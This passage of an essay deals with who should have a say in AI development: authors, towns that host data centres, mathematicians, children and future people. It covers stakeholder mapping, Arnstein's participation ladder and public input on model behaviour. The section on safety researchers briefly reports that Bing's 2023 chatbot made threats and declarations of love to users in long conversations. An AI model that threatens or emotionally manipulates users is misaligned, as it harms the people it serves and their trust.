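The 91% figure is good evidence that authors and publishers care about how companies use their work. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found a median claims rate of 9% in a sample of consumer class actions, though most of those cases involved far smaller sums. The settlement is weaker evidence that authors have a right to decide whether a company trains on their books. Anthropic paid because of how it got the books, and under Alsup's ruling a company that bought a copy of each one could have trained on them without permission.

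Authors are not a single party either. A book's author and its publisher may both claim the same payment. The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, describes a procedure for claimants who disagree about the split, and the administrator extended the time for sending in evidence from 30 days to 60. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that some objectors thought the payout too small and the lawyers' share too large, but the judge rejected their objections. The settlement covers only books on a fixed list. People who wrote forum posts or shared photographs also supplied training data, but they have no such list or guild, and each usually has too little at stake to hire a lawyer.

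A court in Manhattan has yet to decide whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases were joined before Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025, and the parties have now asked him to rule without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law, because models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers call it unlicensed copying that yields competing products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside the case on November 6, 2026, a sign that many others see a stake in the answer. According to *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild,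 2026), the two sides had finished their written arguments by late November, and the court has yet to schedule a hearing. Writers will have waited more than three years for a ruling, though OpenAI could have asked them about using their work before it trained its models.

### Towns that host data centres

Training and running large models takes warehouses full of chips, which need land, electricity and often water. A town that hosts one of these data centres may gain jobs, investment and property tax revenue, but its residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on the local grid. They know things about their water supply and their neighbours that a developer in California doesn't. They also have some control over whether a data centre is built, because local governments grant permits and many towns allow residents to force a vote.

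In August 2025 the city council of Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved an agreement for a $15 billion, 670-acre data centre campus that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The campus would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts of electricity. Residents responded with a ballot initiative, according to the elections reference site Ballotpedia. In April 2026 they voted by about two to one to restrict future data centres, too late to affect the approved campus. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, calls the vote the first of its kind.

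In Michigan's August 2026 primaries, at least 14 opponents of data centres defeated candidates who supported them, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Citizens, not elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures, and 77% of voters sided against data centres, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers,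 Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

These places were not a random sample, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Some of the questions were also only advisory. But opposition seems to extend well beyond these places. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

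It is harder to say how much of the anger came from exclusion and how much from the data centres themselves. There is some evidence for exclusion. In Festus, Missouri, where residents were fighting a $6 billion project, a county candidate won a primary after criticising how officials had communicated about it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. Mahoney traces the national movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups had challenged the pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI and the lack of public oversight. But an organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people kept bringing up their utility bills, which consultation alone would not lower. Money was also an issue in Texas, where the sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. A local campaigner quoted in Ruddock's (2026)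 *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* said that rural voters compared such sums with the closure of their schools. Earlier consultation might not have won these votes, but the companies would have learned what residents objected to while they could still change the site, the terms or who paid for the power.

### Research communities

AI companies use scientific problems to train and advertise their models, which in 2026 began to solve famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians have a stake in the credit for their work, the purpose of their field, and how it trains students, who learn by working on problems that a model may now solve first. Only mathematicians can judge whether a new result matters, and somebody has to turn a long machine-made proof into ideas that other people can use.

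In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others from 10 countries met in Leiden, the Netherlands. A smaller group then spent eight months drafting a statement and collecting comments from other mathematicians. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026) holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans and that nobody should use mathematical work as training data without consent. It also calls for results to be published in peer-reviewed journals, with press releases only in support. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the text. The drafters observed that mathematicians have recognised standing in universities and public policy but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly shapes their field.

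On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in the field, declared that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that a solution is only a means to understanding and that companies rush to announce results, leaving no time to explain the methods or cite earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that one of the 25, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. AI companies had hired and consulted many mathematicians, but this gave them the knowledge of those individuals without the agreement of the profession.

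Not every mathematician agreed with the declaration. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, for example when computers began to assist with proofs, and that AI will change them again. Tim Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, published his reasons for not signing. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that the medallists had no time for a consultation like the one at Leiden. The Leiden group thought that students and early-career mathematicians, none of whom has a Fields Medal, had the most to lose. A company that wants to hear from mathematicians should therefore treat the 25 as one part of the profession and seek out doctoral students as well.

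### Safety researchers and governments

Safety researchers study how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. They have no larger personal stake than anyone else, so the reason to include them is their expertise. Researchers outside AI companies have little power because they depend on developers for access. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to public testers. Within days, users had drawn threats and declarations of love from it in long conversations, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. Since ordinary users found the fault so quickly, outside researchers would very likely have found it with a week's access before the launch.

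Governments have a stake in security, jobs and public services, and they buy a lot of AI. They know about threats that they cannot discuss openly, and only they can make rules that bind every company. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first settling how it would comply with European privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with an age check and a form that let people opt out of having their data used for training. Few governments have this much leverage. Smaller and poorer countries often lack both a market large enough to matter to developers and a place in the talks where other countries set the rules.

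### Parties that cannot speak for themselves

Young children, people not yet born and, on some views, AI systems may have interests in a decision but cannot argue for them. They need a proxy to take part on their behalf. Goodin's two requirements for a guardian, knowing the interests and acting on them, are a good start. Experience suggests a third requirement, that nobody with an opposing interest should be able to remove the proxy.

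Organisers usually choose proxies for children by relationship or profession. Parents know their own child best, but their interests can differ from the child's. For example, a parent may want to read everything a 15-year-old writes to a chatbot, while the 15-year-old needs somewhere private to ask about sex or trouble at home. Teachers see many children and have a professional duty to them, but organisers may overlook teachers too. *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI* (Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues, 2026) examines Ghana's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2035, in which education is a major pillar. It finds the strategy strong on AI literacy and skills for work, but underdeveloped on safeguards for children, teachers' own judgment and participation in governance. It also cites studies that found a similar emphasis on preparing workers in other countries' strategies. A government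 that speaks for children can easily represent the economy's future need for workers instead of what the children need now.

Companies have made the same kind of mistake. In 2024 a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In November 2025, after further lawsuits, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Many teenagers do not need a proxy. Nyaaba and colleagues cite research in which middle and high school students raised concerns about surveillance, privacy and relying too heavily on AI. An organiser can ask older children directly, with their parents' permission, and use proxies for those too young to answer.

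The interests of people not yet born matter most in decisions that nobody can reverse. One way to represent them is to create an office. Israel's parliament set up a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but let the post lapse in 2006. Hungary set up a similar ombudsman, then merged the post into another office in 2012 and made it less independent. In both countries, the people whose plans the office could obstruct also controlled the office. Another way is to ask living people to speak for future generations. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060, and they gave more weight to difficult, long-term projects than residents who spoke for the present. A company could try this in an afternoon, but participants imagine descendants who think much as they do.

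Future people also cannot correct the proxies who speak for them today, whereas a child can grow up and say that the proxy was wrong. Anyone can therefore claim to speak for future people in support of almost any policy. One safeguard is to limit the proxy to interests that nearly all future people will share, such as being alive and being able to change what their predecessors decided. Another is to appoint two proxies who are likely to disagree and have both publish their reasons.

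People disagree about whether AI systems have interests to represent. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that companies should start to assess this. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, disputed such views in 2025, arguing that there is no evidence of consciousness in today's systems and that treating them as conscious would mislead people. Asking is the usual way to learn a party's interests, but it works badly here because the developer trains the model in how to talk about itself. The developer is also the obvious proxy, but it earns its income from the model's work, which is a serious conflict if AI systems do have interests. For now it seems reasonable to list them on a stakeholder map as an open question, name an outside person to review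 the evidence, and not let the entry outweigh the claims of people.

### How to build a stakeholder map

A stakeholder map records each party's stake, knowledge, power and current voice in one decision, so that gaps are easy to see. The organiser writes the decision at the top because a party's importance can vary greatly from one decision to another.

A list of stakeholders can start with the people closest to the work and move outward. The non-profit ForHumanity, which writes audit criteria for AI, uses five rings in *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*. The innermost is the development team, followed by the rest of the organisation, then customers, suppliers and regulators, then the people whom the customers serve or employ, and finally society, including the environment. Drawing arrows to show who sells to whom and who decides about whom also helps.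 Following them to the end is the quickest way to find people who are affected by a system but don't use it. For example, a company might sell a system to a contractor, which sets it up for a government agency, which uses it on people the company has never heard of.

Many organisers then sort the parties on a grid of power against interest. The standard advice is to closely manage parties with both, and to keep those with interest but little power informed. ForHumanity points out that companies have often neglected this second group, and recommends actively engaging it instead. That is an improvement, but "interest" normally means how much attention a party is paying. People who don't know that a system exists are therefore placed among the parties with little power and little interest, whom the organiser only has to monitor. ForHumanity's example of such a party is the general public. A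 map should instead record how much a party could gain or lose, whether or not it knows about the system.

A table of stakeholders needs separate columns for knowledge and stake, because the two can belong to different groups. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises involving both groups. If the table has only a single column for importance, an organiser can't tell whether a party is included to share its knowledge or to have its interests heard.

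The next step is to identify specific people and organisations in each stakeholder category. Kim and colleagues found that projects mostly recruited through organisations, and all five of their interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. This gets replies, but one interviewee warned that it means "talking to the same people with the same interests". Cold approaches reach new people but often fail. One interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a single collaboration. Payment, evidence of past work and a clear account of what the group could add all seem to help. ForHumanity suggests that a group that makes up 1% of stakeholders should make up at least 1% of participants, but 1% of a 20-person workshop is less than one person, so small groups with a high stake need a reserved place whatever their share.

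Any list that insiders write will have gaps, so ForHumanity tells organisers to treat it as "always open". This means publishing the list while the decision is still open, with an address where anyone can ask to join and a date by which they will get an answer. The organiser should also ask each party who else should be included, and reopen the list when the system gets a new use, enters a new country or attracts a cluster of complaints. When the organiser turns somebody down or cannot reach a group, the map should give the reason so that the next project can try again. One interviewee in Kim and colleagues' study left out a group because the approvals might have added years to the project, but later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

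### A map for the release of a frontier model

Suppose a large American company has trained a new frontier model and must decide whether to release it to the public next month. The ratings in this map are judgments about a typical release of this kind, and a real organiser would revise them with the parties' help.

| Party | Stake | Knowledge | Power | Present voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's executives and investors | High: revenue and the company's value | Test results, costs, rivals' likely moves | High: they decide | Full |
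| Developer's employees | Medium: jobs, shares, reputation | How the model behaves and which tests the company skipped | Medium: they can object or leave | Internal discussion |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Low for any one model | Computing capacity and who is buying it | High: they can limit supply | Contracts and regular meetings |
| Businesses and public bodies that will deploy it | Medium: their services will depend on it | How staff will really use it | Medium: large customers can switch | Early access for large ones, little for small ones |
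| Users | Medium: usefulness, safety, privacy | What they use it for and where it fails | Low singly, high together | Usage data and complaints, mostly after release |
| Affected non-users | High: fraud, false accusations, refused loans or jobs | How errors and misuse reach them | Low | None |
| Workers whose jobs it may replace | High: income | What the job involves beyond the visible tasks | Low without a union | None |
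| Data workers | Low: their stake was in earlier pay and conditions | Gaps and harmful material in the data | Low | None |
| Authors and other data contributors | Medium: income and credit | Who owns the work | Medium: they can sue | Courts, years later |
| Towns with data centres | Low: the site runs whichever model the company releases | Local power and water | High over new sites, none over the release | None on the release |
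| Research communities | Medium: credit, students, the direction of the field | Whether the model's results are new and important | Low: public criticism | Paid advisers and open letters |
| Outside safety researchers | Low personally | How such models fail | Low: they need access | By invitation |
| Governments | High: security and public services | Secret threats, existing law | High in a few countries, low in most | Briefings for a few, none for most |
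| Children | High: learning, safety, attachment to chatbots | Their own experience, if someone asks | None | Through parents, if at all |
| Future people | High if the effects are permanent | None that they can share | None | None |
| AI systems (contested) | Unknown | Unreliable reports about themselves | None | Whatever the developer arranges |

Affected non-users, workers whose jobs the model may replace, and future people have a high stake and no voice. Children are in nearly the same position, as are the governments of most countries, which will be affected by the model but learn of it only when the public does. Chip and cloud suppliers have little at stake in this release but talk to the company every week. Host towns rank low on stake here, but would rank near the top if the same company were mapping the stakeholders for a new data centre.

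The company can reach most of the missing parties within a month. If the model can imitate a voice from a short recording, a charity that helps fraud victims will know which scams it would make easier, and banks will know which of their security checks it would defeat. Unions and freelancers' associations can speak for some of the workers, and a secondary school can gather a group of students. A proxy for future people would mainly need to ask whether the company could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. The company could do so if it kept the weights to itself.

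Suppose a company publishes a list of the stakeholders in its new AI model, and an association of court interpreters writes to say that several courts plan to replace its members with the model. The interpreters belong on the list because they could lose their jobs. They also point out that defendants who speak little English could go to prison because of a mistranslation. Nobody at the company had thought of the defendants, so it adds both groups to the list.

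## How much say to give each party, and how to check that it counted

After listing the court interpreters as a party, the company still has to decide how much say to give them. It could send them a newsletter, ask their opinion or let them block the model's use in court. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sets out the scale that many writers still use to compare such arrangements. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US government programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. She defined participation as power, so each rung of her ladder represents how much control people have over the result, regardless of how many take part.

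### Arnstein's ladder, rung by rung

Arnstein took her examples from American housing and anti-poverty programmes. Most of the AI examples below are hypothetical and describe how a company might treat interpreters and defendants while it builds a system to interpret in court.

1. Manipulation means putting people on a committee to win their support. Members of a neighbourhood council signed a proposal for a $2 million-a-year service centre, and found out after the opening that it only referred people to the same queues across town. An AI company does this if it names an interpreters' association as a "partner" after one vague phone call.
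2. Therapy treats a complaint as a fault in the person complaining. A father told a local anti-poverty board that his baby had died after a hospital doctor sent them home. The board did not investigate the hospital, but invited him to childcare classes. The AI equivalent would be to offer defendants a course in speaking clearly to machines.
3. Informing tells people what will happen, often too late to change it. Residents of Providence, Rhode Island, asked why a plan put four playgrounds in the white part of their neighbourhood and two in the black part. An official replied with a technical talk about costs per square foot, and they gave in. An AI company stays on this rung if it publishes error rates after signing its contract with the courts.
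4. Consultation asks for opinions and promises nothing. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, organisers asked for a show of hands for or against a health clinic and called this participation in planning. A survey of interpreters belongs here if the company is free to ignore it.
5. Placation gives people a few seats, or a right to advise, while others keep the decision. Two interpreters on a twelve-member advisory board would be an example.
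6. Partnership shares power under rules that neither side can change alone. In Philadelphia, residents won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. An AI company could agree not to launch until a joint panel with interpreters and defence lawyers had approved its tests.
7. Delegated power gives citizens the dominant say. A residents' corporation in New Haven held 11 of 21 board seats and received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes something similar for high-risk AI, with paid community bodies that have authority over what evaluators test and what a system must achieve before deployment.
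8. Citizen control means that people run the programme themselves. Black farmers in Alabama ran a marketing cooperative with a federal grant and an elected board. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built speech recognition for the Māori language from its own community's recordings, and it decides who may use them.

Arnstein classed manipulation and therapy as non-participation, and informing, consultation and placation as tokenism. In her scheme, citizens hold power only from partnership upwards. *The Right to AI* places the users of most AI systems at informing or consultation at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism when they give nobody an enforceable right to influence the system.

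Organisers rarely offer the upper rungs of the ladder unprompted. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so because residents had angrily demanded it. Parties with a strong claim but no leverage will therefore tend to stay low on the ladder, unless the organiser decides how much say they get by something other than how loudly they complain.

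### Why a higher rung is not always better

Consultation sometimes works even when the people consulted have no veto. Planners in Denver thought that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their pay cheques, so the planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit services instead. The residents knew something the planners did not, and the planners were still willing to change the plan.

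Power can also go to the wrong people. If interpreters controlled the release of a system that competes with them, they might block it even where it served defendants better than a tired interpreter on a bad phone line. Arnstein listed several objections to community control, including higher costs and the risk that opportunists would treat poor residents with as much disdain as officials had. She wrote that these arguments were "not to be taken lightly", but she also took seriously the residents' reply that everything else had failed.

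An organiser has to set a party's level of say separately for each decision, because a single rung on Arnstein's ladder cannot describe the party's position across several decisions. A defendant might reasonably have a veto over the use of interpreting software at their own trial, a representative on the panel that tests it, and only a survey about the voice it uses. Arnstein thought that real life might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless were a single bloc.

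Her ladder does not measure whether people know enough to use their power. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* proposes a different ladder that includes being informed, for both primary and secondary stakeholders. Being informed matters a great deal in court, where a defendant who speaks no English cannot tell when the interpretation is wrong and so may not know when to use a veto.

### What 80 AI projects let people decide

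Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 projects by Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. The reviewers searched a large archive of computing papers and the leading AI conferences for projects that used participatory methods to design an AI system. Two of the reviewers coded each paper on four dimensions of participation: why the project wanted it, what was open to discussion, who took part, and what form it took. On each dimension, a project could consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process.

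| Dimension | What the 80 projects did |
|---|---|
| Why | All 80 wanted a better user experience and 52 wanted to match people's values or preferences, but only 8 wanted people to shape the system's scope and purpose |
| What was on the table | All 80 took input on the user interface, 8 took input on the model itself, and none let people rule out AI |
| Who | Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74, and only 3 involved community members throughout |
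| What form | 68 asked for preferences or values, for example in surveys or workshops, and 57 of those asked only once |

Most projects only consulted people. The zero for ruling out AI is partly to be expected, because a project that dropped AI after talking to people would probably not have produced a paper about an AI system. That does not explain the low figure of 8 for scope and purpose. Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences, so they may have missed projects that appeared only in journals or policy reports.

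Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who mostly blamed their managers' priorities and a lack of time and money. One admitted, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours", but added that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because token participation can strengthen the people already in charge and crowd out something better.

Many projects saved time by using proxies. Teachers stood in for children, actors played patients, and some teams trained a model on people's preferences and let it vote on their behalf. One interviewee, who had built such a model to allocate resources, found that many participants had changed their priorities by the end of the exercise, so a model trained on their early answers would have voted for things they no longer wanted.

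*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection, catalogues 131 participatory AI projects. It includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and excludes those that merely tested a product on users. Communities led 39 of the projects, and only 6 were public consultations. These figures seem more encouraging, but because of how the projects were selected, they are not good evidence that practice has improved. Even among these projects, people rarely helped build the model. Only 16 projects involved them in training and 9 in model development, compared with 85 in defining the problem.

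### What companies involve people for

Research papers contain little information about ordinary companies, so the study by Kallina and colleagues is useful. They began with 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments, research institutes and charities, and left out companies' own guidance. They found five benefits these organisations expect from involving stakeholders, then used their survey and interviews to estimate how far current company practice could deliver each one.

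| Expected benefit | Organisations citing it, out of 29 | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision-making power towards affected people | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which the system will work | 26 | Medium, but for a narrow set of parties |
| Foreseeing risks | 22 | Medium, but for a narrow set of parties |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
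| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low |

Companies get the benefits of stakeholder involvement that help them sell the product. When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% of practitioners chose understanding people's needs and 48% chose better usability, but only 11% chose giving agency to the people affected. Legal requirements were chosen by 28%, who ranked them second in importance among their reasons. This somewhat supports the researchers' proposal that the law should require companies to report, at the outset, how they agreed on a system's purpose with affected communities.

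In the same survey, end users took part in 58% of the projects, but affected non-users took part in only 11% and the general public in 4%. Of the 42 practitioners who expected their system to affect non-users, only six had involved any. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant link between expecting to affect a group and involving it, though with so few cases the test could easily have missed a real one.

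Companies mostly involved stakeholders late. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, which companies usually do after they have fixed a system's purpose and main features. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or the people it affected. Eight said that what stakeholders wanted could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management's concern was the bad press.

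The sample has several weaknesses. Prolific, the paid online pool that supplied 99 of the 130 respondents, had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related filters and self-reports. A quarter of respondents had less than a year's experience, 82% were men and 84% lived in Europe. Kallina and colleagues argue that participants interested in stakeholder involvement probably make the industry look better than it is. This is plausible for the interviewees, who volunteered from the survey, but less so for paid survey respondents. A general survey like this also provides little information about the few frontier developers.

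### Participation washing and what happens after launch

Participation washing means claiming that people were included when their input could not change the decision. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned AI researchers about it. The paper drew on fields such as international development, where organisers had used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. It also pointed out that many people already participate in AI as unpaid labour, for example when they label photographs to prove to a website that they are human. It contrasted this work with short-term consultation and with long partnerships aimed at justice.

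Participation washing can be unintentional. A design team may consult people sincerely and then discover that its managers had already decided. The team's sincerity does not help the participants, whose names now lend support to a decision they could not affect. Park warns that this kind of engagement can give a harmful technology "a veneer of social good".

Even people who had real influence over a design usually lose it at launch. Marine Collins Ragnet, who has done fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, argues this in the OECD's *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle* (2026). Developers keep changing AI systems through new data, updates and new uses, and each change calls for a decision. But once the design phase ends, control tends to return to whoever built or commissioned the system, who can still claim to have consulted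 the community. Sloane and colleagues add that companies expect a product to spread to new places without new costs, so the original consultation covers less and less of its use. A court interpreting system that Spanish interpreters in Texas helped design might be used for Somali speakers in Minnesota a year later, without anyone having consulted them.

Lasting participation is expensive. In Malawi, Collins Ragnet's team and its local partners are building a system for reporting crises by voice, and community councils are meant to oversee its data, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payment for participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows, according to Collins Ragnet, who gives no figures. The councils may also be too slow for an emergency, and a short-term grant can run out while the system is still in use. The project is at an early stage, so it is better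 evidence of what lasting participation costs than of whether it works. An organiser who promises people a say after launch should include that cost in the running budget, as with servers.

There may be easier ways to keep some leverage. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems built from separate models, so a contributor can withdraw a model and the rest will still run. The researchers built and ran their own test systems, so we don't yet know whether a company would let contributors withdraw their models.

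### Choosing the level of say

Four features of a decision help to set the level: how much a party has at stake, whether anyone could reverse the decision, how urgent it is and how much of it must stay secret. Stake and reversibility bear on how much power a party should have. Urgency and secrecy bear on when the party uses that power and who uses it on its behalf, although organisers often treat them as reasons to take it away. An organiser can work through them in this order:

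1. Consult every party on the list and answer it in writing. A party with a legal right or democratic authority over the decision keeps whatever power that gives it.
2. If the decision could harm a party deeply or repeatedly, let that party force a reconsideration, so that the organiser must stop, respond to the objection publicly and decide again.
3. If nobody could undo the harm, give the party a veto or a share in the decision. If the two sides cannot agree, the option that is easier to reverse goes ahead.
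4. If waiting would itself hurt people, agree beforehand who may act alone, and make the action lapse unless the other parties confirm it by a set date. A launch date is not an emergency.
5. If details must stay secret, show them to a few vetted people whom the parties have chosen, give those people the same power, and set a date for publishing the rest.

A party should not get a veto that mainly protects its income and harms people with more to lose. It can still force others to reconsider a decision, which is often enough to get a good argument heard.

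For the court interpreting system, the procedure might give these results:

| Decision | Stake | Reversible? | Urgent? | Secret? | Who gets what say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether software may replace a human interpreter at criminal trials | Very high for defendants, high for interpreters | No, once someone has served a sentence | No | No | Legislators or judges set the rule; each defendant can insist on a human; interpreters can force a reconsideration |
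| Which voice and screen layout to use | Low | Yes, within days | No | No | The company decides after consulting defendants, interpreters and court clerks |
| Whether to suspend the system after a serious mistranslation | High for defendants | Yes | Yes | No | Any judge or duty interpreter can suspend it at once; a joint panel confirms or lifts the suspension within a week |
| How to fix a flaw that lets outsiders alter transcripts | High for defendants | Partly | Yes | Until the company has fixed it | The company makes the repair; two vetted panel members can order the system offline; the company then publishes the flaw and tells the defendants affected |

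Defendants have a veto over one of these decisions and are only consulted about another. The duty interpreter has a personal interest in suspending the system, but the panel can correct a needless suspension after a few days of human interpreting. A mistranslation that nobody stops could send someone to prison. The company should not fill in the table alone, because it could call any awkward decision urgent or secret. The parties should agree on the ratings before the process starts and revisit them when the system gets a new use.

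### Checking what happened to each input

Someone outside the process should be able to trace what a party said to a decision, a stated reason and, where the organiser agreed, a change. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger" for this purpose, which links each contribution to the change it led to, and each change to a test that the developer can repeat on later versions. If a later version fails the test, an authorised community representative can ask for the affected function to be paused. The organisation using the system must have agreed in advance to honour such requests.

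Mushkani checked the documents of four urban planning projects against this standard. Three only partly linked people's contributions to changes, and the fourth did not link them at all. Only one set out its terms of payment. Better private records may exist. The proposal still needs a trial in a working public service, and Mushkani warns that organisations may focus on filling in the fields without giving up any power.

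For most projects a spreadsheet will do. Before asking anyone anything, the organiser writes down which decisions are open and what kind of answer would change the plan. Each input then gets a row:

| What the party said | Decision | Answer and reason | Change | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters: the system turns "I might have" into "I did" | Whether the model is ready | Accepted, because it alters testimony | The company retrains the model on hedged answers | Replay 300 hedged answers on every new version |
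| Defence lawyers: clients cannot tell when the system is wrong | How courts may use it | Accepted in part: a human cannot check every hearing live | The court keeps the audio so that a human can check it later | Interpreters check a sample every month |
| Interpreters: use humans for every hearing | Where courts may use it | Rejected for parking fines, where waits are long and nobody risks prison | None | Review complaints after six months |

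The organiser sends the rows back to the people who spoke and asks whether they are accurate. An independent reviewer then traces a few of them through to the product. Refusing a suggestion for a good reason passes this check. The share of suggestions accepted is a poor measure, because a company can accept every comment about wording while rejecting every comment about whether to launch.

Some processes could not have changed anything, and outsiders can often recognise them without seeing the company's files. These are the signs to look for:

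- The company had signed the contract or committed to a launch date before it asked anyone.
- Nobody could propose dropping the project.
- The questions had only one sensible answer, like the show of hands for a health clinic.
- The organiser picked all the participants, and they answer to no group of their own.
- Nobody who heard the comments could change the decision or reach someone who could.
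- Participants had no time or expert help. Philadelphia's officials brought an application of more than 400 pages to a hastily called meeting and asked for an endorsement there.
- The final report counts meetings and comments but names no change and gives no reasons for refusals.

A binding contract signed beforehand is nearly conclusive evidence that participants had a real say in whatever it fixed. The other signs are weaker alone, since even hand-picked participants occasionally change a manager's mind. A process that changed nothing may still have been honest, if everyone consulted liked the plan. The best way to tell an honest process from a token one is the organiser's note, dated before the first meeting, of what would have changed the plan.

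## Asking the public how an AI model should behave

AI developers write documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents cover questions such as whether a chatbot should give opinions on politics, or what it should tell someone who plans to take an illegal drug. Staff normally write them, but several companies have tried asking the public. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews such projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

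An organiser frames the question, recruits participants, informs them, collects their views, combines the views, uses the result to train the model or set policy, and reports back. What people think can get lost or distorted at any of these steps.

### Framing the question

Suppose a company wants to know how the public thinks its chatbot should handle questions about illegal drugs. If it asks "Should our chatbot help people take illegal drugs?", most people will probably say no. If it shows them a message from a 19-year-old who has taken a pill at a party and now feels ill, most will probably want the chatbot to help. Both questions concern the same rule, so the company can largely determine the answer by choosing which question to ask.

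General principles are easy to turn into rules, but people who agree on a principle may disagree about how it applies to the 19-year-old. Asking about specific cases reveals those disagreements, but it takes many cases, and somebody has to work out a rule from the answers. It seems best to use both, starting with cases and then asking the same people whether they accept the rule drawn from their answers.

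### Recruiting participants

The cheapest way to recruit is to ask for volunteers, for example through a link in the app, and this can reach many people. The political theorist Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users from 159 countries in one week. In a random sample of that size, chance would shift a percentage by only about 0.3 points. But only Claude users were interviewed, so people who are affected by Claude but don't use it had no chance to take part, and interviewing more users would not have reached them.

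A quota panel is a pool of people who have signed up with a survey company, which fills quotas so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, gender and income. This corrects only the imbalances that the company measures, and people who answer online surveys for money may well be more comfortable with technology than the rest of the population.

Random selection starts from a nearly complete list, such as a register of addresses, and gives everyone on it a known chance of being invited. Governments often recruit citizens' assemblies this way. Most people decline, so organisers send many extra invitations and then choose a group that matches the population from those who accept. Random selection is slow and expensive, and many countries have no suitable list. But it is the best method for claiming that a result represents a whole population, and the standard margin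 of error strictly applies only to random samples.

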